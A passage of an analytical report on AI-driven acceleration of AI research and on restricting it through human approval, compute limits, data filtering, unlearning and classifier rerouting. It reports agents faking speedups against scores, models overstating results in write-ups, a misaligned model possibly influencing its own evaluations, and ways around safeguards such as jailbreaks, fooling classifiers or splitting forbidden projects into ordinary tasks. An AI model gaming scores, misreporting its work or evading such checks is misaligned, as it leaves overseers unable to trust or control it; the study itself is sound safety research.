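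Anthropic has run into the same problem with code review. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can enter the codebase. Anthropic estimates that if it had read every past change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but it means a model now checks a model's work at a step where people used to do all the checking.

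Even when a person makes the final decision, the model may have helped produce the evidence. Nobody can tell from a checkpoint's weights whether it is safe or more capable, so the person has to rely on tests. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. It thought the risk was not significant in this case because it had found no sign of dangerous, coherent goals. That reasoning is partly circular, since some of the evidence about the model's goals presumably came from the same evaluations. Anthropic expects the pressure to grow and warns that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

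An approval step can also help self-improvement, by rejecting models that are worse than earlier ones. Most of the searches in *RSIBench-Data* ended on a checkpoint worse than their best, so a loop that always adopted its newest model would often have regressed. But the agents could reject the worse checkpoints themselves. In all 12 runs on mathematics, science and command-line work, they submitted a checkpoint that had reached their highest trial score. A developer that cares only about performance therefore has little need for a human approver, and the reason to have one is safety.

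The cost of keeping people in this position rises as agents get faster. Suppose that developing a new model takes $w$ weeks and that approving it takes a further $h$ weeks, during which no other work on the next generation proceeds. The number of generations per year is

$$N = \frac{52}{w + h}.$$

A company that spends 12 weeks developing each generation and 4 weeks reviewing it completes 3.25 generations a year, and dropping the review would raise that by a third. If agents cut development to one week, the company could complete 10.4 generations a year with the same review, or 52 without it. The review would then be the main obstacle to a fivefold speedup, and a company with close competitors would be under strong pressure to shorten it, hand it to a model, or let work on the next generation begin before it ends.

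A review can block recursive self-improvement only if the approver is prepared to refuse; a review that always ends in approval only slows it. In Anthropic's review of Opus 4.6, specialist teams tested the model, another team criticised their findings, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, decided which safety standard applied. One question was whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Benchmarks could no longer settle this, so Anthropic relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought it could.

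A different answer would not by itself have kept the model out of research. Under the policy at the time, Anthropic would have had to meet a security standard that it was already applying and explain how it had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The second requirement could have delayed the model's use, or stopped it if the company had failed to make a convincing case. But once Anthropic had met both requirements, the policy would have let it use a model capable of automating its research to build the next one.

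## How much AI research current systems can do

What an agent achieves with a given permission depends on which parts of AI research it can do. There are four main parts:

- engineering: writing code, building infrastructure and keeping training jobs running;
- running specified experiments: testing and refining something towards a goal that someone else has set;
- choosing experiments: deciding what to test next, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, all of which take research taste;
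- inventing methods: finding a training technique or architecture that works better than the existing ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work of a leading AI company more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each one. Four parts are enough for judging restrictions, because agents do markedly worse once they have to choose or invent something themselves. The researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* likewise expected AI to automate engineering more easily than the generation of ideas.

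### Engineering

Agents can now do nearly all the engineering that a research project needs. The best independent evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, et al., 2026), which tested agents on the central questions of two papers. Both had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data unlike the data it was built for.

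Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented AI chips, a virtual machine and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The only technical problem people had to fix was a bug in the harness. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

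According to Anthropic, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks from the company's staff without needing correction in May 2026, up from 26 percent six months earlier. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because another Claude model judged which attempts succeeded, and the mix of tasks may have changed over the period. The trend is consistent with the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer and with results on CORE-Bench, a public test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems' scores on that test rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

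Some of this engineering would never have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. No company would have assigned someone to that job for four years, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much sooner the next model will arrive.

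### Running specified experiments

When a person sets the goal and a program can score the result, AI agents often beat skilled researchers. In Anthropic's speed test, for example, Claude's speedup rose from about 3x to about 52x in less than a year, far above what a skilled researcher achieves in a day.

Harness design shows a similar pattern. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the start-up Weco in which one agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code. The result beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years. Some of the apparent speedups along the way were fake, a common problem when an agent works towards a score. Hidden tests and private scoring prevented cheating better than instructions not to cheat.

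Anthropic's most ambitious example is a research project in AI safety. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Let $P_{\text{weak}}$ be the weak supervisor's own performance, $P_{\text{strong}}$ the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and $P$ its performance under the weak model's supervision. The share of the gap that a method recovers is

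$$\frac{P - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}.$$

In roughly a week, two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap between a weak model's score and the strong model's ceiling. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 percent. If the weak model scored 60 and the ceiling were 80, the researchers' method would bring the strong model to 64.6 and the agents' method to 79.4. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment to test them, shared findings with one another and tried again.

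The comparison is uneven because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people each working one 40-hour week. The extra hours may not matter much to a company, since the whole project used only about $18,000 of computing power. A more serious problem is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An improvement found on small models contributes to recursive self-improvement only if it also works on the models that do the research.

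People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. Kirgis and colleagues therefore group the project with verifiable tasks, in which an agent can check its progress against an automatic score. The agent can then try many things and keep what works, which makes up for a good deal of poor judgment.

### Choosing experiments

Most research decisions come without a score. To measure how well Claude makes them, Anthropic collected sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a model did badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments where the researcher took a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

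The judge preferred the next move suggested by Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, to the researcher's own 51 percent of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments at which its researchers had gone wrong, so these figures can't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

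The two results allow a rough estimate of how the model would do overall. Suppose a fraction $q$ of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong. The model then has the better idea with probability

$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q),$$

which exceeds one half only if $q$ is above about 0.68. A researcher would have to go wrong in more than two thirds of decisions before it made sense to let the model decide everything. But a model can be useful well short of that point. A researcher who asks for a second opinion and can recognise a better idea gains from the model's good suggestions and loses little from the bad ones.

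Nobody could overrule the agents in the NeurIPS test, and their poor judgment hurt their papers. The reviewers scored the papers 2 ("Reject") and 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale of 1 to 6. Beforehand, the collaborators' median estimate was that each paper had a 30 percent chance of at least a weak accept.

The agents' problems began when they tested their hypotheses, which reviewers found similar to the ones the original authors had started with. The agents used small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, got weak results and gave up on the hypotheses. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected its hypotheses one after another, then presented the failures as a finding. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that none could work.

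Neither agent lacked resources. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline by a day when the first drafts were inadequate.

The agents could also have learned from the AI reviewers they sent their drafts to, which included a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. Telling fatal problems from minor ones is a large part of research taste, but the reviewer listed them together and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again.

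If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train models to do better research by using the reviewers' verdicts as rewards. The experiment can't show that AI reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in the harness that OpenAI built for its own models, produced nearly all the same failures. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with the newer GPT-6 Sol, more than half of the model's untested proposals for ordinary language models made them worse, which is consistent with these results.

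### Inventing methods

Of all the parts of AI research, current systems have the weakest record at invention. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this called InnovationEval. Epoch AI asked models to find an innovation that improved training as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method invented by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen this method.

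GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. A company that let such agents report their own progress would need to check the reports, especially if it used them to decide what goes into the next training run.

Two newer models with prior knowledge of the human method did better, though they still did not fully match it. Their results are not evidence of invention, because recalling an idea is easier than coming up with it. They do suggest that part of the difficulty is making a good idea work.

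The target was also demanding, because Epoch AI chose a successful idea from the many that researchers around the world try. A typical human researcher with the same budget might well fail to match it too. The test therefore shows that these models could not reliably produce a notable invention on demand, but it does not show that they are worse at inventing than most researchers.

Some AI-written research has passed peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, and writes and reviews the paper. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the second version of the system submitted three papers to a workshop and one scored above the acceptance threshold, which is a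 poor rate if the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions. Peer review is also unreliable. When two NeurIPS committees assessed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

These tests cover older models than the ones companies use internally, so they may understate what the best systems could invent in late 2026. They also measure agents working alone, whereas agents at an AI company work for people who already have ideas.

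### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that agents with these weaknesses speed up AI development by more than the modest amount one might expect.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR reached its estimate. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

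The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

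Critics have also questioned whether the data show faster progress or a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found a good fit with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, a smaller increase than METR's headline figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support a jump with no change of pace afterwards. The unreleased models that METR added to the graph rule that out.

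The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR credits AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. Taken at face value, this means that without AI, other factors would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's statement that the gains it could identify in the Mythos jump were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the staff responsible, who had worked with an earlier, weaker generation of models. This is compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. However, the paper does give a reason not to credit AI with the whole rise since then.

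Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what holds research back. Anthropic said it withheld information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since compute multipliers are among the company's most valuable secrets. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

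Anthropic's own estimate was similar. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of an August report put the acceleration just below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

METR also found that, without human help, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

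### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI describes a similar division of work between agents and people in its own research. In July 2026 the company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and safety does not mention this.

According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" on schedule. An intern carries out projects that someone else has chosen, so the announcement is consistent with the tests of judgment and invention. OpenAI's next goal, a fully automated researcher, would also have to choose the projects.

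The *Technical primer*, published in November by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the same arrangement across the industry. In some projects, AI systems propose and test their own ideas, but people still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

### Fast progress with little invention

These findings are consistent if people decide what to try and agents let each person get much more done. A researcher with an idea for a training method once had to write the code, fix the bugs and run each comparison. Agents now do most of that, so the researcher can test many more ideas and the company can find good methods sooner, even if the agents invent nothing themselves.

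Anthropic argues that this is enough to drive most progress. Ideas as significant as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Kirgis and colleagues are less sure, since nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the companies' progress depends on open-ended research and how much comes from optimising a known measure.

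The speedup of researchers' work must be much larger than the speedup of progress as a whole. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find compute multipliers. Let $g_c$ be the growth rate of training compute and $g_s$ the growth rate from multipliers. If AI speeds up only the multipliers, by a factor $m$, overall progress speeds up by

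$$\frac{g_c + m\,g_s}{g_c + g_s}.$$

If compute and multipliers used to contribute equally, $m$ must be 3 for overall progress to double.

Finding multipliers takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, and tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration came from AI, Cotra estimates that labour increased by a factor of four to nine. Each new multiplier is also harder to find than the last, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten, equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast.

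Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold, but this is weak support because people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds them up. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

A tenfold speedup would leave people time for little besides setting direction. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the original work still needs a person, the whole can go at most ten times faster, even if agents do the rest instantly. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work, which would allow a more than tenfold speedup. Combining this limit with Cotra's model, and assuming that compute and multipliers previously contributed equally, shows how much the human share matters.

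| Share of research work that needs a person | Most that labour can speed up | Most that discovery of multipliers can speed up | Most that overall progress can speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5x | 2.2x | 1.6x |
| 10% | 10x | 3.2x | 2.1x |
| 5% | 20x | 4.5x | 2.7x |
| 1% | 100x | 10x | 5.5x |

On these assumptions, a company whose researchers must still do a tenth of the work themselves can roughly double its old pace but not triple it. The acceleration would fade over time, because multipliers keep getting harder to find and the labour speedup could not rise to compensate. Weak research taste in AI would then cap recursive self-improvement as well as slow it.

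The cap would last only as long as the human share stayed the same, and there are signs that it is shrinking. Claude's record on next steps rose from 51 to 64 percent in five months. A model can take over many small decisions, such as which setting to test next, without inventing anything, and each one moves the company down the table. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

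The model is crude because labour and experiments may not matter equally, and a company can raise its computing budget faster than before. METR's measure also covers well-specified tasks, which agents help with most, so progress on abilities that are harder to score may have sped up less.

### What this means for restrictions

As long as agents mainly speed up the execution of research, restrictions on execution have the most effect. If an agent cannot run code or start training jobs, people must do most of the work themselves, at the old speed. Limits on computing power also matter, because agents with mediocre judgment need to run many experiments to find one that works.

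The skills that now speed up AI research are largely programming, debugging and careful testing, which customers also want. Withholding the ability to invent would achieve much less than withholding these skills, because current models have little of that ability.

Human direction already limits the pace of AI research, but no rule requires it. People choose the experiments because they are better at it than models are. A company could turn this into a restriction by requiring a person to approve each new line of research. The rule would do little to hold research back in late 2026, when people make most of those decisions anyway, but it would hold research back much more once models made better decisions than people. A company that wants such a rule therefore has good reason to adopt it early.

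If AI systems became better at inventing methods, limits on code execution, weights and pipeline access would be less effective, because the systems could still suggest new training methods to people. Stolen weights would also become more dangerous, because the thieves could rely on the model for ideas and would need fewer experts of their own. Computing power would remain a constraint, because even a good idea has to be tested at scale.

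Developers may not get a clear warning of this change. InnovationEval works only with a method that is absent from the model's training data, and two newer models had already learned the one Epoch AI chose. Each new generation therefore needs a new method that researchers have kept out of the training data. Tests like the one with the unpublished papers also need willing authors and days of expert review. Companies may use their most capable models to develop successors before anyone outside can test those models.

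## Limits on a model's ability to do AI research

A model that can't run code, copy its weights or start a training job can still tell an engineer how to train a better model. To close that route, a developer can try to take away the skill instead of the resources. The case for doing so has three premises:

- nearly every route to self-improvement needs the ability to do AI research;
- a developer can remove that ability without ruining the model for other work;
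- the removal lasts.

If all three premises are true, a developer could give the model tools, chips and access to every research meeting without getting a much better successor. The first premise has exceptions, mainly fine-tuning with a recipe that people designed and harness edits that amount to debugging. These exceptions allow some improvement, but the argument depends mostly on the other two premises.

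### How a developer can withhold the skill

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, so the most direct way to limit its ability to do AI research is to leave that subject out of the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program removed every document with two or more matches to a blocklist of terms, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A less strict version, used for the last stage of training, had a small classifier check the matching documents and keep those it judged harmless. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained.

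Removing whole documents from the training data can waste useful text, since an article about growing vegetables may mention salmonella only once. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the training program either did not train the model to predict those tokens or replaced them with a placeholder.

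Unlearning starts from a model that already has the knowledge. A leading method, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces random activity inside the network, while activity on other text stays much the same.

Some newer methods work during pretraining without simply discarding the data. *DETER* (2026) tests whether regular updates that suppress a subject can make that subject harder for the model to learn later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another technique, which confines the knowledge to a small set of parameters that the developer can delete before release. The developer then has one model with the skill and one without it.

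Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests but doesn't remove the model's knowledge. With rerouting, a classifier checks each request and sends the flagged ones to a weaker model. A developer can also train a narrow system on one kind of data for one kind of task, so that it never learns to do AI research.

| Method | What happens to the skill | How someone could get it back |
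|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The model learns little of it | Much further training, or papers in the prompt |
| Unlearning | Fine-tuning suppresses it | A little further training |
| Refusal training | It stays in the weights | A jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the refusal) or fine-tuning |
| Rerouting | It stays in the stronger model | Fooling the classifier, or using the model without it |
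| Narrow system | It never forms | Building a different system |

### "Cannot", "declines" and "cannot yet"

A model that declines to help with AI research may be no more useful to a user than one that lacks the skill, but it can still do the work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites research that describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Anyone who bypasses the fine-tuning gets the whole skill at once, and the developer can leave the fine-tuning off its own copy.

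Researchers can test whether a model lacks a skill or merely declines to use it by trying to train the skill back in. If the skill returns after a few examples, the model probably had it all along. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers regard resistance to many such attempts as strong evidence that a model lacks the skill.

A model may also be unable to do research because it isn't good enough yet. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Nobody imposed this limit, and it could disappear with the next release, so it gives a developer no lasting protection.

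### Separating research from other abilities

Part of AI research is specialist knowledge, such as how to split a training run across thousands of chips or which learning rates suit a large model. A filter could plausibly detect much of this. The rest is programming, mathematics and experimental reasoning, which customers want for work unrelated to AI.

Rathi and Radford's medical experiment gives some idea of how much a filter harms related subjects. Their filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions and were slightly worse at biology, but their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall. If programming is related to AI research roughly as biology is to medicine, a filter on AI research might make a model slightly worse at programming without affecting its other abilities.

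That comparison probably understates the difficulty of filtering. Programming makes up far more of AI research than biology does of a medical exam, and the line between what to remove and what to keep is harder to draw. The code that trains a language model uses many of the same libraries as code that trains a model to spot card fraud. Filtering out all such code would remove a skill that banks and hospitals pay for, but keeping it would leave the model able to do much of AI research.

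A vague border also makes the filter less effective, because the classifier makes more mistakes. When Rathi and Radford deliberately swapped some of the labels, even a small rise in the error rate weakened the filter considerably. They could make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, but the more aggressive filters lowered performance overall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that experiments with pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give results, so a developer would find it hard to correct a poor choice of filter.

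Many researchers doubt that there is much of a border between programming and AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a progression in which AI systems first help with programming and then gradually take over research. One, from a leading AI company, thought that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D", with perhaps a little more work needed.

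These interviews date from August and September 2025 and record expectations, not measurements. Later tests partly contradict them, because agents that could do nearly all the engineering in a research project still chose experiments badly and invented little. A model can therefore, to some extent, have the engineering skills without the others. That doesn't help this restriction much, because the engineering skills that now speed up AI development are the ones customers want.

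Customers' requests provide the best evidence that a developer could restrict a model's help with AI research with little effect on its other uses. When Anthropic first restricted help with building frontier models (the most capable models of the day), it estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to the system card extract that Willison (2026) published. But the estimate covers only a set of tasks, and a model does those tasks with general abilities. A developer can block the requests with little effect on customers and still be unable to remove those abilities.

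Filtering out specialist knowledge about language models could still be worthwhile. A good programmer who had never read about them would need some time to become useful at an AI company, and a filtered model might start from a similar position. That would slow the model down until it learned the missing material.

### How long the removal lasts

For biology, filtering the training data has withstood fine-tuning much better than other safeguards have. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning their filtered models on text about biological threats. The models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models with other safeguards could withstand. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

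Rathi and Radford measured the loss as a compute slowdown. Let $L_u(C)$ be the error on medical text of a model trained on unfiltered data with computing power $C$, and $L_f(C)$ the error of one trained on filtered data. The slowdown $s$ is the number for which

$$L_u(C/s) = L_f(C).$$

Filtering documents left the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, about as good at predicting medical text as ordinary models trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. Filtering tokens left them about as good as ordinary models trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

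Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines more hardware, better hardware and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, developers would make up for a 30-fold slowdown in about a year and a half and a 7,000-fold slowdown in just under four years. If filtering worked as well for AI research as it did for medicine, it would take a few years for filtered models to know as much about AI research as today's unfiltered ones. The delay could be longer for frontier models, because the slowdown grew with model size.

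Unlearning was much easier to undo than token filtering. Restoring medical knowledge to the largest model took 13 times as much text after the stricter form of filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method. Before any retraining, RMU had done more damage to the model's predictions of medical text, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have picked the method that was easier to undo.

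Filtering also has limits. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each model on 550 billion tokens, more than 1,800 times the 300 million used for fine-tuning. They concede that an attacker able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more. A shortage of good training text might stop the attacker. The biology dataset they used contained about 24,000 documents, and producing it and its companion datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

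Researchers post thousands of AI papers, often with working code, where anyone can download them. Someone who wanted to restore a model's ability to do AI research would need computing power and a few days of data preparation, but no secret knowledge. The amount of public material also means a filter would have more to remove from the training data, and a model can learn from the small amounts it misses. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and Rathi and Radford recall that the model picked up some basic French.

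A filtered model can also look up what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert could hardly answer without the abstract of the right paper but could answer easily with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A further safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the network's processing of dangerous material, stopped them from using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together. A research agent with a search tool would have the same help. Answering a question from an abstract is far easier than designing an experiment, so access to papers would restore a model's factual knowledge sooner than its research judgment. Still, filtering is a weak restriction on an agent that can browse the literature, and it works better when combined with limits on what the agent may read.

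The hardest question is whether results about knowledge also apply to skills. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for broad tendencies such as producing toxic text. Knowledge of how a particular virus works fits the first description, but the ability to do AI research fits it only partly, because a model learns to reason about experiments from text on physics, medicine and debugging as well as machine learning. Rathi and Radford similarly note that their filter identifies text by subject, so it may miss text that teaches the ability without mentioning the subject.

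The effectiveness of filtering may also depend on model size. The researchers suggest that very capable models might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through, which would at some point make filtering less effective again. Their larger models already needed less retraining to recover, relative to the computing power used for pretraining. Neither experiment went beyond 7 billion parameters. A much larger model with strong mathematics and programming might work out a good deal of machine learning for itself, but no one has tested this.

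The biology results therefore suggest that a developer could temporarily remove specialist facts about AI research from a model, particularly one without a search tool. They give little reason to expect that a developer could permanently remove the model's ability to do AI research.

### What developers have tried on AI research itself

No published work from 2026 appears to filter AI research out of a model's training data or make a model unlearn it. Filters in use target other material. The one described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) removes duplicates, personal information and sexual content. The closest proposal, from Rathi and Radford, is to filter out text about alignment and evaluation, such as descriptions of the tests researchers use to catch misbehaving models. That would make a model worse at deceiving its developers, but it would still know how to train a successor.

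The clearest attempt to restrict a model's ability to do AI research is the rerouting system in Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of a model Anthropic released in June 2026. Its classifiers look for several kinds of request, including those that would accelerate frontier AI development. Anthropic's examples are building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing chips. The other version of the model, Claude Mythos 5, was released at the same time and has no special safeguards.

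At first, users would not be told when the restriction applied. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make its answers less effective by altering the prompt, steering the activity inside the network or adding a few specially trained weights. The plan angered researchers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Anthropic had backed down by June 11, according to Dent (2026) in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Users can now see when a flagged request goes to a weaker Claude model. On the API, flagged requests fail with an explanation unless the programmer has set up a fallback.

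*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains the technical reason for making the safeguard silent. Many jailbreaks work by trial and error, and attackers can learn from a visible refusal that an attempt has failed, but not from a slightly worse answer. The silence also prevents honest users from noticing and reporting mistakes, and from knowing whether the model can't do a task or is deliberately giving a worse answer. The essay's author and friends who work on AI safety could not tell whether their own research would trigger the safeguard, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

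The essay also predicted that the classifier would flag other AI research, because the boundary between it and frontier development is blurry. One commenter reported losing access to Fable 5 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The problem seems to have eased, since Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists frontier development among the categories with the lowest rates of false alarms as of September 2026. The category is also deliberately narrow. Anthropic reroutes much more of biology, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable" for professional biology research as a result. Rerouting AI research as broadly would presumably make the model unusable for professional machine-learning research too.

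The system does little to restrict recursive self-improvement. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, which did nearly all the engineering for two research projects in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. A rival company therefore loses only the difference in ability between Opus and Fable. It could also try splitting a forbidden project into ordinary programming tasks, few of which would look like frontier development on their own.

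The classifier also does not stop Anthropic from using the unrestricted version for its own research, and was never meant to. The restriction therefore slows self-improvement at other companies but not at the one with the strongest version of the model. Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up developers who may lack adequate safeguards, though it admits it is unsure how severe that risk is. The essay on silent safeguards criticizes this approach, arguing that withholding the best research help from everyone else concentrates power in the company that keeps it.

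Developers have commercial reasons to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI companies to do this, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason was that a company would not want to help its competitors. If they are right, companies would withhold this capability from customers even without a safety policy, in order to speed up their own research.

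### Narrow systems

Building a narrow system avoids most of the difficulties of removing AI research skills from a general one. ESM-2, for example, is a language model trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. It cannot write a training script, so its developer does not have to remove that skill or decide which related skills to remove with it. Teaching ESM-2 to do AI research would amount to building another model, which gives much stronger reason to expect this restriction to last than those imposed by other methods.

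A model with limited ability to do AI research could still deliver some of the benefits people most want from AI. Designing a medicine, for example, doesn't obviously require the ability to debug a training run. A society worried about recursive self-improvement could build excellent tools for studying proteins, forecasting weather or translating text and stop there. It would give up much less than if it ended AI development altogether.

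A narrow system, such as a protein model, can still be dangerous in its own field. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left certain viral genomes out of its training data, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites work showing that fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the abilities the developers had been worried about. A narrow system can also contribute to AI development if its field is useful there. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has already improved circuits in production chips, and a system that did nothing else would still make the next model cheaper to train. People would have to do the rest of the research, though, so the self-improvement loop would be slow.

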